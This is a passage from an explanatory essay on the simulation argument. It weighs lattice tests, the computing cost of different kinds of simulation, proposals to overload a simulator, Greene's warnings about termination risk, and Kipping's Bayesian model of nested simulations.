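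A bigger weakness, which the physicists themselves point out, is that present-day lattice simulations routinely include corrections that hide many effects of the grid. The physicists therefore think only the very earliest universe simulations would lack such corrections. But they maintain that a finite computer must use some non-zero grid spacing, so detection remains possible in principle.

Bostrom sees little reason for superintelligent simulators to use a technique as crude as a uniform grid over the whole observable universe, which he calls "wildly computationally profligate". Vazza's numbers support him. At the largest spacing the cosmic rays allow, the grid would have about 4 × 10^161 points, while the observable universe can hold only 3.5 × 10^124 bits. A host universe like ours therefore could not store the kind of simulation the test is meant to detect. Simulators who generated sensory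 impressions directly would leave no grid to find, and could also fake the readings.

In 2017, Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that a common method can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems on classical computers. Some news reports presented this as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom gives a similar answer to this result: simulators could use quantum computers, or produce the appearance of such a system without computing its physics.

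### Do cheap simulations outnumber costly ones?

Perhaps the host universe's physics allows far larger computers than ours does, large enough to run Vazza's detailed Earth. Bostrom still thinks we would be unlikely to live in that simulation, because the same computing power could run a far greater number of simplified ones. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating one mind takes 10^15 to 10^20 operations per second and simulating a universe takes more than 10^80. They conclude that simulations centred on one observer should be the most numerous, because they need little computing power.

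That conclusion is based on the number of simulations, but the simulation argument is based on the number of people. Suppose simulators run a thousand single-mind simulations and one shared world of eight billion. Single-mind simulations make up 99.9% of the total, but only about one person in eight million lives in a single-mind simulation. The relevant measure is therefore the number of observers a simulator gets per computing operation.

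Let a mind cost c operations per second, and let the surroundings cost w for one person alone or W for a world that m people share. Then:

cost per mind, alone = c + w

cost per mind, shared = c + W/m

A shared world needs less computing per mind than private worlds do whenever W, the computing for the shared surroundings, is less than m × w, the number of minds times the computing for one person's private surroundings. With eight billion people, this holds as long as the shared surroundings need less than eight billion times as much computing as one person's private surroundings. The table uses 10^17 operations per second for a mind and, purely for illustration, the same amount again for private surroundings.

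| Cost of the shared surroundings, in operations per second | Cost per mind in the shared world | Observers for the same budget, compared with single-mind simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 10^17 | twice as many |
| 8 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^17 | the same |
| 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^20 | about 600 times fewer |
| 4 × 10^82 (Vazza's coarse Earth) | 5 × 10^72 | about 10^55 times fewer |

Bostrom's point about detailed worlds holds up well. Even if a host had enough computing power to simulate Earth in the detail Vazza assumes, almost no observers would live in such a simulation unless simulators used almost none of their computing power on less demanding ones.

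The case for single-mind simulations is much weaker, because people's surroundings overlap. If each of eight billion people sees 100 square kilometres closely in a lifetime, simulating their surroundings separately would require about 1,600 times the Earth's surface area in total. A single-mind simulation also has to include convincing fake people who don't add to the number of observers, whereas the people you meet in a shared world are observers whose minds are already being simulated. A shared world does have to keep everyone's observations consistent, and if that took a great deal of computing, single-mind simulations would have the advantage.

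What people run depends on more than how much computing it takes. In the LessWrong discussion *are we so good to simulate*, one participant objects that if astronomically many things take little computing, finite resources will cover only a few of them. The essay *On Falsifying the Simulation Hypothesis (or Embracing its Predictions)* answers this sort of worry by arguing that not every simulator has to prefer simple simulations, because the few who do could quickly run more simulations than the rest.

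That argument works when some worlds need far less computing per person than others. If simple worlds need a thousandth as much, simulators who put 1% of their computing into them would still produce about ten times as many people there as in the more demanding worlds. The argument doesn't work when comparing single-mind simulations with a shared world that needs little computing, because both have to simulate the minds themselves. If both need about the same computing per person and single-mind simulations get 1% of the total, they contain about 1% of the people. A historian studying a society would want the shared world anyway.

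Some people may have more reason than others to suspect they are in a partial simulation. Bostrom suggests that in simulations that run only a few important people in full detail, famous and influential people would make up a disproportionate share of the observers. Someone like Elon Musk could then treat his extraordinary life as extra evidence that he is simulated. By the same reasoning, an ordinary life is weak evidence against being the person a simulation is built around.

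## Testing a simulator's limits, and what finite limits do to the odds

If people in a simulation can learn almost nothing about the simulator's computer by watching their world, they could try to overload it instead. In *Simulation Inferences*, Gwern suggests several ways to increase the computing power needed to run our world, and asks whether trying them would be wise.

### Making the world more expensive to run

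One idea is to send out von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever material they find. As they multiply, the probes could eventually reach the most distant parts of the universe. A simulator relying on lazy evaluation would then have to compute places that nobody had looked at before. Gwern points out that this adds work only for a simulator who takes such shortcuts. One who computes every particle already simulates the metal in the probes, wherever it goes.

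Even a simulator that takes shortcuts might need little extra computation, since it could wait to compute each probe until the probe's signal was due to reach us. Gwern also links to an essay that makes a more general objection, that observers can hold only a fixed amount of information about the universe, so new observations rearrange that information without requiring more computation.

Because long calculations are harder to fake, Gwern also suggests a brute-force search on something like Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A computer can keep testing even numbers for as long as it has power.

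A more ambitious plan is to run every possible program. Some programs never stop, so running them one after another would get stuck at the first endless loop. Dovetailing avoids this by starting one new program in each round and running one more step of every program already under way:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
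| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

Suppose program 1 loops forever and program 2 prints an answer at its third step. Dovetailing reaches that answer in round 4, on the eighth step overall. It eventually runs every step of every program, although it never finishes.

### What Rice's theorem blocks

Gwern also suggests hiding our programs inside layers of virtual machines, which imitate computers in software so that other programs can run on them. A simulated processor might run an operating system that hosts a second operating system, which runs an interpreter for one programming language, which runs an interpreter for another. Gwern easily reaches five or six layers this way. The hope is that the layers would prevent simulators from finding a way to get the same result with less computation.

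Rice's theorem supports this. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as printing the number 7 when run, rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

To see why, suppose a checker program could determine whether any given program prints 7. For any program P, we could write a new one that runs P, discards its output and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 if and only if P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every P.

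Simulators therefore can't have a universal method for working out what our programs do without running them, but they can still find shortcuts for particular programs. For example, a simulator who had proved the Goldbach conjecture could correctly report that our program searching for exceptions had found none so far, without running it.

More importantly, a simulator can run our machines step by step without understanding them. Adding layers then delays our answers but doesn't increase the simulator's workload, because a processor performs the same number of operations per second whether it runs a program directly or through six virtual machines.

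Fabrice Bellard's QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of processor on another, shows that imitating a computer efficiently requires little understanding. It translates instructions in chunks and stores the translations for reuse, which in some cases lets it run nearly as fast as the real hardware. The computing power a simulator needs to run our computers therefore depends mainly on how much hardware we build.

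### Our machines compared with our brains

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centres have the computing power of about 12 million H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That is roughly 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, which implies a total equivalent to about 44 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so all the world's AI chips together would perform about 9 × 10^22 operations per second.

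The 44 million may be somewhat high. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that 16 million were in operation at the end of 2025, and the total had tripled that year. At that pace, there would have been about 30 million by July 2026.

On Bostrom's figures, eight billion brains need 10^24 to 10^27 operations per second (8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^26 before rounding). On the higher chip count, AI hardware provides about 11% of the low estimate and 0.01% of the high one. Including the Bitcoin network at its 2019 level would roughly double these percentages.

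That share is growing fast. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the installed total keeps growing at that rate, AI chips will match the low estimate for brains around the end of 2028 and the high one around 2036.

Simulating the chips could also take more computation than their rated speed suggests. Each arithmetic operation involves many logical steps, perhaps hundreds, so a simulator who reproduced every logic gate might already use more computation on our machines than on our minds, if brains need as little as the low estimate. Bostrom foresaw in 2003 that machines might eventually account for most of the computation.

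### Why we wouldn't notice a slowdown

Suppose the host computer performs 10^27 operations per second, and our world grows from needing 10^27 operations per simulated second to needing 10^28. Each second of our time then takes ten seconds in the host universe. But our clocks, computers and thoughts all slow down by the same factor, so a stopwatch in our world still measures one second. We could multiply our computing a thousandfold and never detect the slowdown.

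Running more slowly doesn't free memory, though. If the memory fills up, the simulator has to add more, drop some detail or stop something. Gwern wonders whether there might be a grand version of the "OOM killer", the part of Linux that ends a program when the computer runs out of memory. A Goldbach search would be unlikely to trigger it, since the search can forget each number after checking it. Dovetailing would be more likely to trigger it, because it has to keep track of more and more unfinished programs, but even dovetailing can't fill more memory than we have built.

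The simulators might also intervene before they run out of anything. Bostrom suggests that they could prevent civilizations from using excessive computing power, or end a civilization soon after it began doing so. He adds that ending a civilization needn't mean ending the individuals in it.

### Does survival show that we aren't in a simulation?

Gwern argues that the higher we push the limits without disaster, the more confident we should be that we aren't in a simulation. To test this, suppose we start with even odds. If we are in a simulation, its budget is equally likely to run out at any of the next 40 orders of magnitude of growth in our computing, and our world ends when it does. If we aren't, there is no budget to exhaust. After ten orders of magnitude have passed safely:

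P(simulation) = (0.5 × 30/40) / (0.5 × 30/40 + 0.5) = 0.375 / 0.875 ≈ 43%

So Gwern is right about the direction, but a ten-billion-fold increase in computing has only moved the probability from 50% to 43%. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take about 25 years. The size of the shift also depends heavily on what we assume about the budget:

| Assumption | Probability of a simulation after ten safe orders of magnitude |
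|---|---|
| Budget equally likely to run out at any of 40 orders of magnitude | 43% |
| The same, but only one simulator in ten lets an overload show | 49.4% |
| Each order of magnitude half as likely as the one before | 0.1% |

The middle row seems closest to our situation, because a simulator can hide a lack of speed by taking longer. Gwern argues that a higher limit requires a larger host universe and that smaller universes are more parsimonious, which would favour the last row. But a large universe can follow the same short rules as a small one, just as the rules for the Game of Life stay the same on a bigger grid.

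Getting through earlier orders of magnitude safely doesn't make the next one safer, either. On the first row's assumptions, the chance that the next order of magnitude ends our world starts at 1 in 80. After ten safe ones it rises to 1 in 70, because fewer orders of magnitude remain at which the budget could run out.

We also can't count the people whose simulators shut them down. Turchin and colleagues raise this problem when discussing a different danger, that simulators might end a world whose inhabitants suspect they are simulated. People had discussed the simulation argument for about 20 years without anything happening. This is only weak evidence that simulators tolerate such discussion, because anyone looking back would be in a surviving world even if simulators had ended most of the worlds that discussed it.

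The 43% still holds. Suppose there are 100 simulated civilizations and 100 unsimulated ones. After ten orders of magnitude, 75 of the first group and all of the second remain, and 75 out of 175 is again 43%. But if there were a million simulated civilizations for every unsimulated one, 750,000 of them would survive, and a survivor would still almost certainly be in a simulation. The survivors can't easily judge how strict the simulators are, because none of them has been shut down, whether the simulators shut down 1% of worlds or 99%.

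### Whether it is wise to try

Gwern admits that using up the simulators' resources might anger them, but thinks we should carry on, because we may not be in a simulation and living in fear of a "Divine Programmer" would be as terrible as living in fear of God. Gwern adds that economic growth will push us towards the limits anyway.

In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene is more worried, particularly about experiments that test whether we are in a simulation, such as the search for signs of a lattice in cosmic rays. Simulators might run history many times with small changes, for example to study what caused the First World War. If the people in one run discovered they were simulated, that run would stop resembling real history, so the simulators might shut it down.

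Greene compares such an experiment to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun has a bullet in it. If nothing happens, you learn very little, and if the gun goes off, you can't use what you learned. Greene argues that physicists wouldn't run a collider experiment with even a 0.001% chance of destroying the world unless the rewards were extreme and there was no safer way to get them.

Bostrom agrees that we probably shouldn't run a test that would give clear evidence, though he doubts anyone could design one, since the simulators could fake the results. He compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of causing a nuclear explosion. This is foolish because it won't work, and it would be more foolish if it could. Philosophical arguments don't carry the same risk, because unsimulated civilizations would come up with them too.

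In Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies to Greene that simulators who watch us closely enough to notice the discovery would also have read Greene's warning in the *New York Times*, and could rig the experiment in advance. He takes the risk of overload more seriously, but expects us to have superintelligent advisers by the time it matters.

Turchin and colleagues consider overload the most probable reason for a shutdown. Greene distinguishes a giant computer proving theorems, which needs a bounded and predictable amount of power, from ancestor-simulations. If we run those, the people in them may run their own, and so on, until the demand explodes.

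That distinction looks weaker if our simulators run our hardware step by step. Every simulation we start, and every simulation inside it, must share the operations of a computer we built. Simulating that computer takes the same amount of computing whether it is running a civilization or searching for primes. The demand for computing grows explosively only if the simulators try to give each new level as much as the one above.

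Another of Greene's arguments doesn't depend on the resources that simulations require. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her life so far. It will terminate any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Should the Margaret now deciding run it?

Greene gives running the program a value of 1 if Margaret is the original and −1 if she is simulated, and gives leaving it alone a value of 0. Suppose there would be a million copies, all reasoning as she does. If she decides to run it, the original presumably did too, so she is almost certainly a copy. Running the program then has an expected value of almost −1, so she should leave it alone. If she expects to leave it alone for reasons the original would share, there are no copies and she can conclude that she is the original.

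This reasoning treats Margaret's choice as evidence about what the original did, as in evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and some versions give her no stable answer. Running the program looks more dangerous as she becomes surer that she will run it, and safer as she becomes surer that she won't.

If whole civilizations reason like Margaret, almost none will run ancestor-simulations, which is the second of Bostrom's three options. Turchin and colleagues object that at least some civilizations will accept the risk. This is a serious problem for Greene, because a few reckless civilizations could run enough simulations to outnumber all unsimulated people. The reasoning is also much weaker if aliens are simulating us, since we have less reason to think they would decide as we do.

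### Simulations inside simulations

A finite computer limits how deeply simulations can nest, even if nobody shuts any of them down. Suppose the host has one ultimate laptop, with about 2 × 10^31 bits of memory, and every world splits its memory equally among a thousand simulations. Worlds on the first simulated level get 2 × 10^28 bits each, and those on the second get 2 × 10^25. Worlds on the third would get 2 × 10^22, less than the 8 × 10^22 bits needed to store the synapses of eight billion people. Nesting would have to stop at the second level unless the worlds below it were smaller.

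Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, works out where most worlds would be in such a hierarchy. The unsimulated civilization is generation 1, and it runs λ simulated worlds, which make up generation 2. Each of those has a probability p of running λ worlds of its own, so each later generation has, on average, pλ times as many worlds as the one before, until the computing power runs out.

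If the last generation has n worlds, the one before it has n/(pλ), the one before that n/(pλ)², and so on. As long as pλ is greater than 1 and there are many worlds in all:

total ≈ n × (1 + 1/(pλ) + 1/(pλ)² + …) = n / (1 − 1/(pλ))

share in the last generation = n / total ≈ 1 − 1/(pλ)

With λ = 1,000 and p = 1%, pλ is 10 and the share is 90%. Four generations would look like this:

| Generation | Worlds | Worlds that run simulations |
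|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 0 |

The last generation has 100,000 of the 111,001 worlds, and only 111 worlds, or about one in a thousand, run a simulation. Bostrom similarly concluded in 2025 that most civilizations may be simulated ones that never run genuine simulations of their own, unless the unsimulated universe allows infinite computation.

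The physicist Sean Carroll sees a contradiction in this. He described it in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, after an audience member at a conference raised the point about shrinking resources. The argument starts from the premise that civilizations are fairly easy to simulate, but it leads to the conclusion that we are probably in a simulation, and if so, probably at the lowest level, where nobody can simulate a civilization. Carroll infers that one of the premises must be false. He mainly suspects the assumption that we are typical observers, and he also has some doubts about how easy such simulations are.

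Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still run very detailed simulations that fell just short of producing conscious minds. They would reasonably suspect that simulating conscious minds was possible, and so would arrive at Bostrom's three options as we have.

Bostrom's response to a different objection also helps here. If we aren't in a simulation, our evidence about what computers can do is accurate, and his argument holds. If we are in one, somebody's computer was powerful enough to simulate us, whatever ours can do. Our own inability to run such simulations therefore wouldn't contradict the premise unless the premise were about our computers.

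### Kipping's fifty per cent

Kipping's main target is the claim, associated with Elon Musk, that the odds are a billion to one against our living in the unsimulated world. Such odds take it for granted that somebody runs the simulations. Kipping therefore weighs two possibilities: either nobody ever runs them (Bostrom's first two options combined), or somebody does and there are N simulated worlds. With a probability of one half for each:

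P(we live in a simulation) = ½ × N / (N + 1)

The chance that we live in a simulation is 25% if there is one simulated world and just under 50% if there are 111,000, as in the example. More simulations can't raise it above 50%. A bigger computing budget allows more worlds, but after the first hundred or so, extra ones barely change the odds.

The ceiling of 50% comes entirely from the equal prior. If we replace the one half with s, our initial confidence that somebody runs such simulations, the answer cannot exceed s. Spreading our confidence evenly over Bostrom's three options, as his 2003 paper roughly recommended, lowers the ceiling to a third. Somebody who starts out 90% sure that civilizations run simulations would get an answer of nearly 90%. Kipping considers one half generous, because a hierarchy of simulated worlds is a more complicated hypothesis than a single physical world. But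 his calculation gives no independent reason to believe that civilizations cannot run simulations or choose not to.

The prior would stop mattering if we started running such simulations ourselves, since that would rule out the possibility that nobody ever does. In the example, 111 worlds run simulations and one of them is unsimulated, so the probability that we are in a simulation would rise from just under 50% to about 99%.
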